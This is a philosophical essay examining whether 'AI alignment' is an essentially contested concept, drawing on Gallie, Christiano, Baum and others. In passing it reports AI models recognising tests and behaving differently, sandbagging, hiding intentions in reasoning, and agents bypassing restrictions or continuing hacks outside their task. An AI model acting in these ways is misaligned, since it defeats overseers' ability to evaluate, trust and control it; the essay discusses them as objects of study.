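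Waldron does not treat all differing accounts as rivals. For example, legal theorists have written several lists of the qualities that laws should have, such as being public, consistent and not retroactive. The lists vary, but he thinks the theorists are filling in the details of more or less the same view.

However, a shared problem can be too vague to show that people are disagreeing about the same concept. Poets and doctors could both claim to answer the question of how to live well, but nobody would conclude that they held rival views of one concept. The problem has to be specific enough that accepting one answer gives a person some reason to reject another.

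Gray's remark also raises the question of why anyone would enter a contest that nobody can win. Waldron admits that a participant wants to refute her opponents but cannot expect them to concede. She can reasonably hope that her contribution will improve the argument and everyone's sense of the ideal. To philosophers who see no point in arguing without the prospect of victory, he says "Get over it", but he adds that this reply is a cop-out unless whoever gives it can explain what the particular dispute is good for.

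### Concept and conception

Many philosophers explain what people with rival views share by distinguishing a concept from conceptions of it. John Rawls used the distinction in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), observing that people with different conceptions of justice can agree that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims. This shared idea is the concept, and people's conceptions differ on which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. In Ehrenberg's example, everyone may agree that justice means giving people what they are due, while some think this requires redistributing property and others think it requires protecting it.

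In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin imagines a father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly. The father has some examples in mind, but he expects the instruction to cover situations he has never thought about. If one of the children later convinces him that something he considered fair is unfair, he will say that his instruction always prohibited it, not that he has changed the instruction. Dworkin concludes that the father meant his children to follow the concept of fairness rather than his own conception of it. If he had meant his own conception, the children could have settled any question by finding out what he thought when he spoke.

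One objection is that people who disagree about the standard for applying a concept must be talking about different things. But a father and child can apply different standards of fairness, and the child can still correct the father. This would be impossible if each were only reporting a private meaning.

As Pennanen notices, the distinction between concept and conception seems to conflict with Waldron's reading, because it places agreement at the centre of the concept, where he places the dispute. Much of this tension disappears if we distinguish a core description from core cases. Two people can both accept Rawls's description of justice and disagree about whether their society is a clear example of it. The philosopher Christine Swanton, who criticised Gallie in 1985, would drop the distinction between concept and conception altogether. Van der Burg replies that her argument works only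 if all the conceptions must share a core. He prefers William Connolly's view that such concepts are clusters of many criteria. People can weigh and interpret these criteria differently, and may add or remove some.

Another objection is that people who seem to dispute a concept may in fact disagree about something else. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes argued that several accounts of power share one concept, in which A exercises power over B by affecting B in a way contrary to B's interests. One account covers only who wins open conflicts, and another also covers who keeps issues off the agenda. Lukes's own account adds the power to shape people's desires so that no conflict arises. According to Clarke, K. I. Macdonald objected that these theorists disagree about values and perspectives, not about the concept of power itself.

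Lukes has a partial answer. Nobody can apply his concept of power without deciding what B's interests are, so using the word brings back the disagreement about values. But Macdonald's point has force wherever people can agree on a neutral description of what A does to B. They can then argue about B's interests separately, without arguing over the word "power".

### Whether one conception could still be best

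Dworkin believed that one conception of a legal concept can be better than its rivals and can supply the right answer to a case. This is compatible with Gallie's view, since Gallie denied only that a general principle could show which use is best. Van der Burg does not think that any conception of an ideal is best in the abstract. For example, giving each person one vote may be the most important part of democracy when citizens choose a government, while participation and accountability may matter more in running a workplace.

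Clarke feared that calling concepts essentially contestable would lead to radical relativism, in which any use is as good as any other. Waldron answers that a concept can have several defensible descriptions and many indefensible ones. People dispute much about democracy, but it is not a living animal, and a private event in one person's life cannot be democratic.

Swanton found a more serious gap in the theory. According to Ehrenberg, she divides it into two claims: that a concept has rival uses people can dispute, and that these disputes are inevitable and endless. The first claim is true of the concept of a building, but the second is not. The distinction between concept and conception supports only the first claim, because people who hold different conceptions may still come to agree on one.

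Van der Burg interprets essentially contestable concepts as ones that refer to ideals, directly or indirectly. An ideal differs from a goal such as winning an Olympic gold medal, which someone can state exactly and then achieve. He thinks an ideal always has a "surplus of meaning", so every formulation leaves out something that a critic may later find important. In 1890, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis described privacy as a right to be left alone, but because of new technology, people have since noticed other things they want privacy to protect. This explains well why settled disputes reopen, but it does not prove that every dispute about an ideal must reopen, and van der Burg accepts that contestability is a matter of degree. Courts and legislatures have defined the secrecy of elections so precisely that people now have little reason to consult the ideal behind it.

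People can also keep working while a dispute remains open. Gray (1978), in *On Liberty, Liberalism and Essential Contestability*, concluded that disagreement about the concept of freedom did not rule out a working definition of liberalism.

### Terms of condemnation

Gallie's essentially contested concepts all describe valued achievements. Freeden objected that people contest terms of condemnation too. Van der Burg notes that scholars have described "injustice", "terrorism" and "rape" as essentially contestable. People who disagree about whether a bombing was terrorism may dispute the word's meaning as persistently as others dispute the meaning of "democracy", so Gallie seems to have mistaken one kind of essentially contested concept for all of them. Anyone who calls an AI system "misaligned" is also using a term of condemnation.

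Pennanen argues that Gallie's own writings do not support extending essential contestedness to words of blame, since Gallie was concerned with achievements that people admire and try to carry on. This is a fair account of what Gallie meant, but it gives no reason to think that words of blame are contested differently from words of praise. Van der Burg includes words of blame by allowing a concept to refer to an ideal negatively, as "injustice" refers to justice.

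Extending Gallie's theory to terrorism creates a problem for it. People who argue about terrorism are not competing to carry on the achievement of an exemplary terrorist, so something else must unite their dispute, such as the shared problem of deciding which political violence nobody may ever use. People who use the same term may even disagree about whether to use it as praise or blame. The legal historian Morton Horwitz denied that a person on the left could call the rule of law an unqualified good, because it restrains benevolent power as well as harmful power. He was still taking part in the argument about the rule of law, so its participants need not all admire the rule of law.

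### Pennanen's verdict

After examining nearly all the literature on Gallie's thesis, Pennanen concluded that attempts to show that essentially contested concepts exist have arguably failed. Most of these attempts look for a structure that would guarantee endless dispute over certain concepts, such as a cluster of criteria or a mixture of description and evaluation. He finds no such structure and infers that no concept is essentially contested simply as a concept.

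Pennanen locates the contest in how people use words. They use a term to propose a solution to an important human problem, and they try to persuade others that their use offers the best one. They may begin with somewhat different concepts, but during the dispute they come to treat their different ideas and standards as parts of one whole, and they contest that whole. A word may therefore be essentially contested in one setting and not in another. Delegates writing a constitution may contest "democracy" in this way, while researchers who count a country as democratic whenever an election has changed its government use the word only to sort data.

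Pennanen's account is less vulnerable to the objection that the rival parties are talking about different things, because it does not require them to share a concept in advance. But people who are merely confused may also treat several ideas as one, and Pennanen says only that the resulting whole is not necessarily confused. His account still needs a test for whether the parties really face a common problem.

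Ehrenberg regards essential contestedness as a framework for understanding certain disputes and thinks people should use it only when it makes a concept clearer. In his view, it may clarify the rule of law but does not clarify the general concept of law.

### Disputes about whether a concept is contested

Other philosophers disagree with Ehrenberg about law, and van der Burg thinks both sides have a reasonable case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that we can describe what law is without relying on any ideal. If so, law cannot be essentially contested. Dworkin and others held that nobody can understand law without the ideals it aims at, such as legality or justice. Van der Burg calls a concept second-order essentially contested when some people reasonably regard it as essentially contested and others reasonably deny this.

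The word "reasonably" matters because someone could propose a neutral definition of almost any evaluative term. For instance, justice could be defined as giving everyone exactly the same. Van der Burg thinks hardly anyone would accept this as the whole meaning of justice, so nobody can reasonably deny that justice is essentially contested.

AI alignment could turn out to resemble law in this respect. Some developers use "aligned" to mean only that a model follows its instructions, while other people adopt Soares and Fallenstein's evaluative definition. These two groups might disagree about whether alignment is essentially contested, and each might have good reasons.

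### What remains of the thesis

A modest version of Gallie's thesis survives these objections. In some practices, people use a term to judge things by an ideal, or by how well they solve a problem, and the ideal or problem is too complex for any single account to satisfy everyone with good reason to care about it. Disputes about the term are then likely to return even after periods of agreement. Freeden calls such concepts "effectively" rather than "essentially" contestable, to avoid suggesting that they are necessarily contestable in all times and places. This version allows that one conception may be better than the others, and that the same word may be undisputed in other practices.

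To show that a term is essentially contested, one must identify the tradition or problem that the rival sides share and explain why accepting one account of it counts against another. Counting the proposed definitions is not enough. The sides must disagree about central cases or about what matters most, not just about borderline cases. There must also be reason to expect that a stipulated definition would leave out something important to at least one side, which would not be true of a stipulated definition of "building".

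Waldron would also keep a version of Gallie's condition VII in which anyone who calls a concept essentially contested should be able to show that the dispute deepens people's understanding of what they are arguing about.

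## Whether alignment meets Gallie's five defining conditions

Nobody appears to have published a test of AI alignment against all of Gallie's conditions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) comes nearest, but it examines "intelligence", as in "artificial general intelligence". It argues that the term is appraisive, internally complex and open to revision, and that rival parties use it knowing that others contest it. It does not settle whether those parties recognise a common exemplar. The verdicts on alignment below are therefore new, although they draw on published arguments about the word "alignment".

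### Condition I: whether "aligned" is a word of praise

In 2018 Paul Christiano wrote that an AI system A is aligned with an operator H if A "is trying to do what H wants it to do". His definition concerns the system's motives rather than its knowledge or ability. An assistant that buys apples because it believes H likes them is aligned even if H prefers oranges. It can also misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect or make a moral mistake and still be aligned. Christiano deliberately separated the problem of getting a system to try to do the right thing from the problem of working out which thing is right.

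On this definition, "aligned with" seems no more appraisive than "taller than". The argument has five steps:

1. To call a system aligned is to say that it stands in a certain relation to someone.
2. The relation is that the system is trying to do what that person wants.
3. Whether a system is trying to do what a person wants is a question of fact, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the person wants good things.
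4. An assistant that obediently writes a fraudster's letters is therefore aligned with the fraudster, and we can say so without crediting it with anything valuable.
5. An appraisive term credits whatever it is applied to with a valued achievement, so "aligned" is not appraisive.

If this is right, alignment fails condition I and cannot be essentially contested.

Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, offers a definition that would make the relation even more explicit. Every claim of alignment would name an aim, such as safety, legality or ethics, and a particular standard for that aim. The larger the share of a system's relevant behaviour that is consistent with the standard, the more aligned it is. Someone who rejects utilitarianism could still report that a robot is highly aligned with utilitarian ethics. Baum similarly imagines a system that terrorists use to attack power and water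 supplies, and calls it unethical but perfectly safe, because it never malfunctions.

The fraudster's assistant is arguably an achievement, since it is hard to make an AI system reliably try to do what anybody wants. Condition I requires a valued achievement, not a moral one, and good bowling has no moral merit either. But a term can name something difficult and valued and still be only a description. Waterproof watches are hard to make and people value them, yet anyone can check whether a watch is waterproof by putting it in water.

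A better reply is that people often call a model aligned without saying what it is aligned with. In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that Claude Mythos 5 had shown a low level of misaligned behaviour, and gave deception and "cooperation with misuse of the model by a user" as examples of such behaviour. By this standard the fraudster's assistant is misaligned because it does what the fraudster wants. In the model's system card, which describes how the model was tested, Anthropic also counts the model's occasional "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals" against its alignment.

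A defender of the neutral reading can answer that "aligned" may be short for "aligned with Anthropic's intentions", which include refusing to help fraudsters. However, the same card states that Mythos 5 shows "more aligned behavior than models from other developers". If Anthropic meant only its own intentions, this comparison would be trivial, because other companies don't build their models to satisfy Anthropic. The comparison is worth making only if other developers ought to aim for the same target. Anthropic could instead define "aligned" by the behaviours it tested for, but it chose those behaviours because it considers them bad.

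Some published definitions of alignment are openly moral. *Concept Alignment* (2024) quotes one that requires AI systems to "act in accordance with our ethical principles and objectives", and objects that even the people who write such definitions leave their meaning unclear.

Calling something "aligned" is praise, but calling it "aligned with the fraudster" is not. "Suitable" works in much the same way. Parents who call a school suitable are recommending it, even if they don't say what it is suitable for, but nobody praises a chemical by calling it suitable for poisoning a well.

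The neutral use is also hard to keep neutral. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann 2026) distinguishes two senses of "misaligned": a system may have departed from a specified target, whether or not this does any harm, or it may have harmful effects. The evaluation group METR used the first sense when it called a hacking case involving OpenAI's agents a "misalignment incident", since the agents had recognised that the attack was outside their intended task and carried on.

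Großmann wants to keep these senses apart but shows how easily they merge. A person's "intention" may be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the person would have endorsed. Unless somebody specifies the intention beforehand, people can describe almost any harm afterwards as unintended. They then appear to be reporting a missed target when they are actually condemning the result.

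Christiano called his definition "extremely imprecise". He considered "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying", and treated clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. This weakens the claim that alignment is a plain question of fact. Suppose the fraudster wants money by Friday, wants to stay out of prison, and wants to be the honest man his daughter thinks he is. An assistant cannot serve all these wants, so anyone who judges whether it is doing "what he wants" must decide which of them matter most. We could adopt a rule, such as always following his latest instruction, but we would need a reason to think it was the right one.

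However, Christiano's admission that his definition is imprecise doesn't show that it is appraisive. "Bald" is also imprecise, but people can apply it without a theory of value. The imprecision supports condition I only where people resolve it by asking which wants deserve to be met.

LaCroix's *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) gives evidence for both sides. He borrows the idea of a principal, a person who delegates a task to someone else, from economics and extends it to people affected by an AI system. A system that predicts where crimes will occur may suit the police but fail residents of a neighbourhood they already patrol too heavily. He concludes that misalignment is always relative to some principal. For sufficiently complex systems, he thinks it is incoherent to speak of alignment "simpliciter", meaning complete alignment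 for everyone relevant.

This sounds like the neutral relation again, but it is compatible with LaCroix's description of alignment as a "relational and evaluative judgment". He wants people to ask whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost", and answering requires a judgment about what is enough and which costs are acceptable. Even if perfect alignment is incoherent, "aligned" can still be a word of praise, just as people who believe no society can be perfectly just can still praise some societies as just.

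Alignment therefore meets condition I when people use the word without naming a target, but not when they specify the target fully. This answer fits Gallie's own practice. He called art "mainly, if not exclusively" an appraisive term, and he set aside several uses of "democracy" before applying his conditions to the one he thought basic. A company that advertises an aligned model could be taking part in an essentially contested dispute, but a researcher who measures how often a chatbot replies in French when told to is not.

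### Condition II: one achievement with several parts

Baum imagines that Peter asks his AI assistant, Adam, to book a restaurant table for his wedding anniversary. Adam gets the table, but may have bribed the staff or threatened the shift manager to do so. Baum therefore distinguishes the outcome of a task from its execution. He also distinguishes Peter's standards from society's, since Peter might not mind the threat.

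Even if everyone agreed about morality, alignment would not be a single quality. In another of Baum's stories, philosophers discover the true moral theory, everyone accepts it, and engineers build it into all AI systems. The Jones family sends one to do the weekly shopping, but it goes to build wells instead, because under the theory it ought to help the people in greatest need. Baum infers that people make several kinds of demand on a system, including moral, legal and practical ones. He calls a system that meets them all together aligned "all-things-considered", though he is unsure whether this is always possible.

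Even one of the parts may require further judgment. Großmann describes an attempt to reduce bias in a language system by removing its association between "receptionist" and "female" while keeping the one between "queen" and "female". The researchers had to decide that the first was a harmful stereotype and the second a legitimate part of the word's meaning.

Condition II also requires people to value the achievement as a whole, and developers do treat alignment this way. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was "a slight regression on overall misaligned behavior" compared with an earlier model. A single score does not prove that its components belong together, since unrelated measures can also be averaged. The parts of alignment are more closely connected because one assistant has to satisfy all of them with the same actions. Peter's wife may not enjoy a dinner that Adam obtained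 with a threat, for example, so failing in one respect can spoil the assistant's success in another.

Alignment meets condition II, most clearly when people are judging a particular system in use. It looks simpler on Christiano's definition, which counts only the system's motives, but an assistant that tries to do what Peter wants must still consider both what he wants done and how he wants it done.

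### Condition III: three judgments of the same change

Suppose a hospital's chatbot keeps telling patients it has passed their messages to a doctor, although it cannot send messages. Its developers reduce these false statements by training it to understand its own situation. It learns that it is an AI model, which tools it has, and how to tell whether it is dealing with a patient or being tested.

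This change is progress for someone whose ideal is task reliability (doing what the developers want), because the chatbot gives more accurate answers. It is also progress for someone whose ideal is social judiciousness (avoiding harm to society), because patients no longer wait for a doctor who hasn't been told anything. But someone whose ideal is takeover avoidance (keeping very capable systems from seizing control) may consider it dangerous, because a model that can recognise a test can behave well during it and differently afterwards. Such a model can also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly so that people underestimate it.

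Models do appear to act on such knowledge. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), quotes results from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, evidence from inside the model indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. As cheema complains, Anthropic revealed little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so the figures do not show that the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it.

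Jha and colleagues attribute such conflicts to the harms each group expects. People concerned about takeover fear misdirected competence, where a system is very good at pursuing the wrong thing. People concerned about society may fear this too, for instance when a system is highly persuasive, but they often fear incompetence, as when a policing system learns crude associations from biased records. Making a system more competent reduces the harms of incompetence but may increase those of misdirected competence.

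Jha and colleagues also distinguish positive alignment, in which a system has the properties we want, from negative alignment, in which it lacks the properties we don't want. "It does only what we want" and "it does nothing that we don't want" are logically equivalent, but people have to examine more behaviour to check for negative alignment. Developers can check whether a model solves a fixed set of mathematical problems, but they cannot list every way in which it might go wrong. A model may therefore get better at mathematics and also invent more facts. Jha and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which invented facts more often than GPT-4.5.

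Task reliability is mainly a positive ideal, while social judiciousness and takeover avoidance are negative ones, and this difference creates a second kind of conflict. For example, many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer might train one until its reasoning never looks objectionable. The model then has the property the developer wanted, but it may have learned to hide its intentions rather than change them.

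These conflicts do not count against condition III, which requires people to rank the parts of one achievement differently. Jha and colleagues deny that any single ideal could unify the three, because one intervention can advance one ideal while setting back another. They compare the ideals to "red all over" and "green all over", which exclude each other, rather than to "red" and "square", which don't. But an intervention can also help one part of a single achievement and harm another, and people need to rank the parts because they cannot always improve them all at once. A drug can strengthen a patient's heart and damage her kidneys, though the condition of both organs is part of her health. In Gallie's game of skittles, a team that bowls faster may bowl less accurately.

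The three ideals also differ from speed and accuracy in a more troublesome way, because people may not be applying them to the same thing. Task reliability concerns behaviour that developers can measure now, while takeover avoidance concerns the aims of systems that may not yet exist. People can rank these as parts of one achievement only if they are judging the same thing. In the hospital example they are, because all three groups are assessing one change to one chatbot, which the developers must either release or not. Researchers who discuss only the aims of a future superintelligence may have no achievement in common with the chatbot's developers. Condition VI addresses whether they at least share an exemplar.

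Some of the disagreement is also about facts. Jha and colleagues observe that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so people who give it a low priority must find it implausible. They also leave open how often research that reduces a model's false statements makes it better at scheming. If it never did, the dispute about the hospital's chatbot would largely disappear. But two people who agreed that the change added a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster could still disagree about how many patients it would have to keep from being misled to justify that risk. Alignment meets condition III wherever people are judging the same system, but evidence could narrow the range of rankings that informed people hold.

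### Condition IV: cases that nobody prescribed for

The contractors who helped align InstructGPT in 2022 ranked written answers. A chatbot that keeps working at a difficult question is being helpful. An AI agent, which can run programs, send email and spend money, may keep working at a difficult task by bypassing a restriction. Persistence, which was part of the achievement in a chatbot, may then count against the agent. In October 2026 OpenAI said that certain misbehaviour by its agents might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

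Developers cannot avoid such surprises by listing cases in advance. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues argue in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) that general-purpose models have too many possible uses and outputs for anyone to list them all, so developers cannot reach "a fully aligned end state" this way. Anthropic has said that it keeps expanding its alignment training to keep pace with its models and that the underlying science is unsettled.

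*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that general principles do not determine how they should be applied, so a developer must also decide how to interpret them in each situation. For example, a developer may tell a model to be honest and kind, and still have to decide what it should tell a frightened patient who asks about her chances but seems not to want the answer. Alignment is therefore persistently vague in Gallie's sense, since the way people used "aligned" last year is not a reliable guide to how they will properly apply it to next year's systems.

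AI systems may also change the standards by which people judge them. Großmann suggests that people who deal with AI agents every day may gradually accept agents making more decisions. A system that makes such decisions might then meet people's standards only because earlier systems had changed those standards.

The concept of alignment can itself change when H has no relevant wants until a case arises. A developer, for example, may never have considered whether an agent should abandon a task or use a password it has found. She forms a view when she sees what the agent did, and in doing so she revises her idea of good conduct in an agent. A critic could object that all this shows change in the world, not in the concept. On Christiano's definition the concept does seem fixed, since an aligned system follows H's wants whatever they are. But the objection fails in cases like the developer's,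 where H had no relevant wants for the agent to follow.

Großmann would limit this kind of revision. He imagines an AI system that invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system is aligned by the standards of the time. If Transformers later cause severe harm, anyone who judges alignment by consequences would have to call the system misaligned decades after it acted. Großmann prefers the approach of negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time, and he would have developers set the target beforehand.

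This would protect individual judgments from hindsight, but the concept would still be open to revision. Developers who had seen the harm would choose a different target for their next system, and no one in 2000 could have told them what it should be, so alignment clearly meets condition IV.

Alignment with a fully specified target is again the exception. "Aligned with the instruction to reply in French" is not open to revision as circumstances change, and it has hardly any parts to rank, as Gallie would have expected of a purely descriptive concept.

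### Condition V: whether the parties know their rivals

Christiano knew of competing definitions when he proposed his own. He wrote that his was significantly narrower than some others and that a broader one would also be defensible. He preferred his because the broader one included many problems that he considered less urgent and likely to need different methods.

Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, objected that the narrow definition left out problems he considered crucial, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by AI. He felt that using the word in Christiano's sense meant implicitly accepting Christiano's priorities. Christiano agreed that it was bad to use a definition to set research priorities by implication, but he still wanted a word for the narrower problem. Each understood the other's criteria and defended his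 own use against them, as condition V requires.

People have fought over "AI safety" in a similar way, but with less sympathy for each other. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky wanted separate names for the projects of preventing AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI systems lend fairly. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that safety work had always used a broad definition, and that the British government was the one trying to narrow it.

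Condition V requires people who use a word to know that others contest it and to have some appreciation of the others' criteria. Yudkowsky and Nelson could both describe the use they opposed. But Yudkowsky also guessed that his opponents were broadening the word to destroy efforts against extinction. Someone who explains a rival use entirely by the rival's tactics meets the first requirement but has not shown that they meet the second.

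Relations between communities can be worse. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) records alignment researchers' complaints that AI ethics researchers dismissed catastrophic risks without sound arguments and used insults such as "spicy autocorrect" for language models. If these complaints were fair, many of the ethics researchers failed condition V.

The complaints also suggest a different difficulty, because they use "Alignment" as the name of one side. People who study biased lending may not want to call their work alignment, and if so, they are not competing for the word. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not always raise social concerns under the heading of alignment, although some have adopted terms such as "thick alignment". They also cite a 2025 study by Roytburg and Miller, which found that researchers in AI ethics and in AI safety mostly cite their own community. The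 two communities may use different criteria for years without seriously considering each other's.

Gallie did not expect every user of a concept to be so self-aware. He thought that critics of painting used the term "colouration" in an essentially contested way, even if most of them would not admit it. A party can meet condition V through the members who argue on its behalf. By this standard, the condition holds among people who argue about what alignment ought to mean, including Christiano, Dai and critics who have adopted the word for their own purposes. It does not hold for an engineer who knows "alignment" only as the name of a stage in training a model, and who may use the word every day without opposing anyone else's use of it.

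## Whether rival users share an original example and gain from competing

Alignment meets Gallie's five defining conditions in some of its uses, but a merely confused term could meet them too. Whether alignment is confused depends on his two remaining conditions. Condition VI requires that rival users all acknowledge an original exemplar, and condition VII requires that their competition plausibly sustains or develops what the exemplar achieved.

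### Wiener's warning and the tales of wishes

The earliest candidate for alignment's exemplar is Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), which warned about the purpose put into a machine. Wiener rejected the common belief that people will always control the machines they make. Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Machines also act much faster than people, so their owners may not understand what a machine is doing until it is too late to stop it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy, and a military machine that wins on points under the rules of its training war game but sacrifices the nation's survival.

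People with different ideals of alignment can each find something to use in this article. An engineer who wants reliable products can start from the bottle factory example. Someone who fears an AI takeover can point to Wiener's remark that as machines improve, they come closer to dominating people. A critic of the technology industry can cite the ending, where Wiener calls it naive to assume that using new powers faster is always better.

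Writers with different aims claim Wiener as an ancestor. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of technical methods, begins its history of the subject with him. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), which discusses both fairer algorithms and AI safety, credits him with an early version of the problem. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) quotes the same warning but presents Wiener as a follower of Aristotle, to support a virtue-based approach to machine ethics.

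However, writers who quote Wiener did not necessarily learn from him. In Gallie's game, each team developed its style by imitating and adapting the exemplar. According to *Large Language Model Alignment*, essentially no one researched alignment for decades after Wiener, so many later writers may have discovered him only after they had started work. Wiener also described a danger without building a machine that avoided it, so researchers can take his warning seriously but have no performance of his to carry on.

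A second candidate for the original example is the wish-granter who obeys too literally. Wiener illustrated the danger with tales about magic. In "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son. More recent writing uses King Midas the same way. Almost everyone would accept these as examples of what an aligned system must not do.

The tales do not all describe the same fault, though. Wiener presents them as stories about literal-minded magic, but in one of them a genie has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees him. The genie intends harm and does not misread anyone's wish. A developer who has Midas in mind will try to make systems understand what people mean, while someone thinking of the genie will worry that a system could understand people perfectly and still harm them. The father's wish raises another problem because it kills someone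 who had not wished for anything. These differences fit condition III, which requires the rivals to rank features differently, but the tales offer only failures and do not show what a good wish-granter would have done for the father.

### The good assistant and the feared takeover

The helpful and honest AI assistant does offer a picture of success. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) suggests that most people with a stake in AI would want a system to be both helpful and harmless, but would disagree about which matters more when the two conflict. Honesty is another quality to rank, for example when a user would be happier with a false answer. People can also examine actual assistants, beginning with InstructGPT, and argue about whether later ones are better.

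The assistant has obvious authority as an example of alignment for companies that sell chatbots, but less for other people who talk about alignment. It appeared years after the word "alignment" did, so the first people to use the word cannot have derived their concept from it. People concerned about takeover also doubt that its good behaviour proves much. Critics concerned with social harm may ask whose values the assistant serves. An assistant that writes persuasive advertisements for a lender may please the lender and harm the borrowers. These critics question whether the assistant is a good example at all, which goes further than ranking its qualities differently.

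The fourth candidate is the feared AI takeover, which would be a negative exemplar, unlike any of Gallie's. Almost nobody wants a takeover, so it may seem to have more authority than any other candidate.

But people can agree that an event would be terrible without letting it guide their work. Jha and colleagues cite prominent researchers who call the fear of takeover "ridiculously overblown" or "nonsense". Other critics accept that AI could cause a catastrophe but object to treating takeover as the standard case. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) argue that the people who define catastrophe decide whose suffering counts as catastrophic, and that racism against Black people already is. The feared takeover therefore has authority for one party to the dispute but not for all.

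### How loose an exemplar can be

None of these candidates has the standing of Gallie's skittles team, but democracy and art have no such exemplar either. For democracy, Gallie accepted a long tradition of struggles against inequality as the exemplar, and allowed that it might really be several independent traditions that were similar enough. He thought its vagueness did not reduce its influence. By this standard, alignment's exemplar could be the series of warnings and experiments from Wiener to present-day assistants, all concerned with making powerful machines serve purposes that people would endorse.

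The best evidence for such a tradition is Stuart Russell's 2014 contribution to the website Edge, in which he proposed that AI researchers should aim to build intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". Before taking any serious action, such a machine would talk with people at length and study their history and literature to find out what they want. The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reports, in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk*, that he compared this aim to containment, which nuclear fusion researchers regard as an intrinsic part of their work.

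Several groups with different accounts of alignment have treated Russell as an authority. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* uses his words to explain that a machine's objective may not match human values, which are "very difficult to pin down". The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford quoted the same passage. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) also takes its goal from a statement Russell made in 2014, although it differs from MIRI in treating alignment as a process in which people and AI systems adapt to each other.

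A tradition this loose may include too much, since designers of lifts and aircraft also want machines to serve people's purposes. Paul Christiano made a similar complaint about defining alignment as whatever makes AI turn out well, because nearly everyone in the field believes their own work does this. We can exclude lifts by limiting the tradition to machines that pursue goals in ways their makers cannot fully foresee.

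This limit also excludes much of the research on AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, but AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Ethics researchers have their own landmark studies, such as one showing that face-analysis software made more errors on some groups than on others. Ethics researchers who speak of "thick alignment" have joined the dispute over the word "alignment", but others can do their work without tracing it to Wiener or Russell.

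*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* considers rival definitions of "AGI" that compare AI with a well-educated adult, with the workers it might replace, or with people's efficiency at learning new skills. It concludes that these definitions measure different quantities. But they all refer to human intelligence, which anyone can observe, so "AGI" has a plausible exemplar even though its users disagree about how to measure it. Alignment has no such exemplar, since nobody has yet seen a superhuman system that reliably serves human purposes. People are not a good substitute, as a commenter on *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem* pointed out, because no person's values are provably aligned with anyone else's.

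*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* does not need to decide whether the exemplar condition is met, because its argument requires only that further evidence about what AI can do will not end the dispute. This is reasonable for a paper meant to help public bodies choose between definitions. But people may also keep disputing a confused term, so persistent disagreement cannot show whether a concept is essentially contested.

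### Two meanings in 2014

Rob Bensinger of MIRI has described how the word was adopted, and his account seems to support the charge of confusion. MIRI had called its subject "Friendly AI" since 2001. By 2014 both MIRI and Russell wanted a new name, and neither liked Bostrom's phrase "the control problem". Bensinger recalls that Russell suggested "the alignment problem" in conversation, and that MIRI and Russell both began to use it in public.

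They gradually discovered that they had understood "Friendly AI" differently, and the difference carried over to the new term. Russell was concerned with giving AI systems good goals that deferred to people. MIRI wanted good outcomes from powerful AI by whatever technical means worked, including limiting a system's abilities or confining it to a "box" cut off from the world. Bensinger warned readers not to rely too heavily on this history, because his colleague Nate Soares had skimmed it and thought it did not quite match his memory.

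Christiano remembers "alignment" having a narrower meaning from the beginning. He says that people at MIRI often used it for the problem of giving a system the right aims, and that the name was meant to suggest pointing the system in the right direction. Bensinger recommended the word to him as a replacement for "AI control" and connected it with the difficulty of getting an AI system to act on its developers' behalf. MIRI's 2014 agenda partly supports Christiano, since it defines an aligned system by the goals it pursues. But he has accepted that an early page by Yudkowsky is evidence of a much broader use.

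If Bensinger is right, there is a good case that the word "alignment" stood for two concepts from the start. Suppose engineers seal a system with hostile goals inside an isolated computer, where it answers mathematics questions and never harms anyone. They have not aligned the system in Russell's sense, but they have made progress on the alignment problem in MIRI's sense. Both claims can be true, so the two sides need not be disagreeing. Neither side noticed the difference at first, so their use of the same word does not show that they meant the same thing by it.

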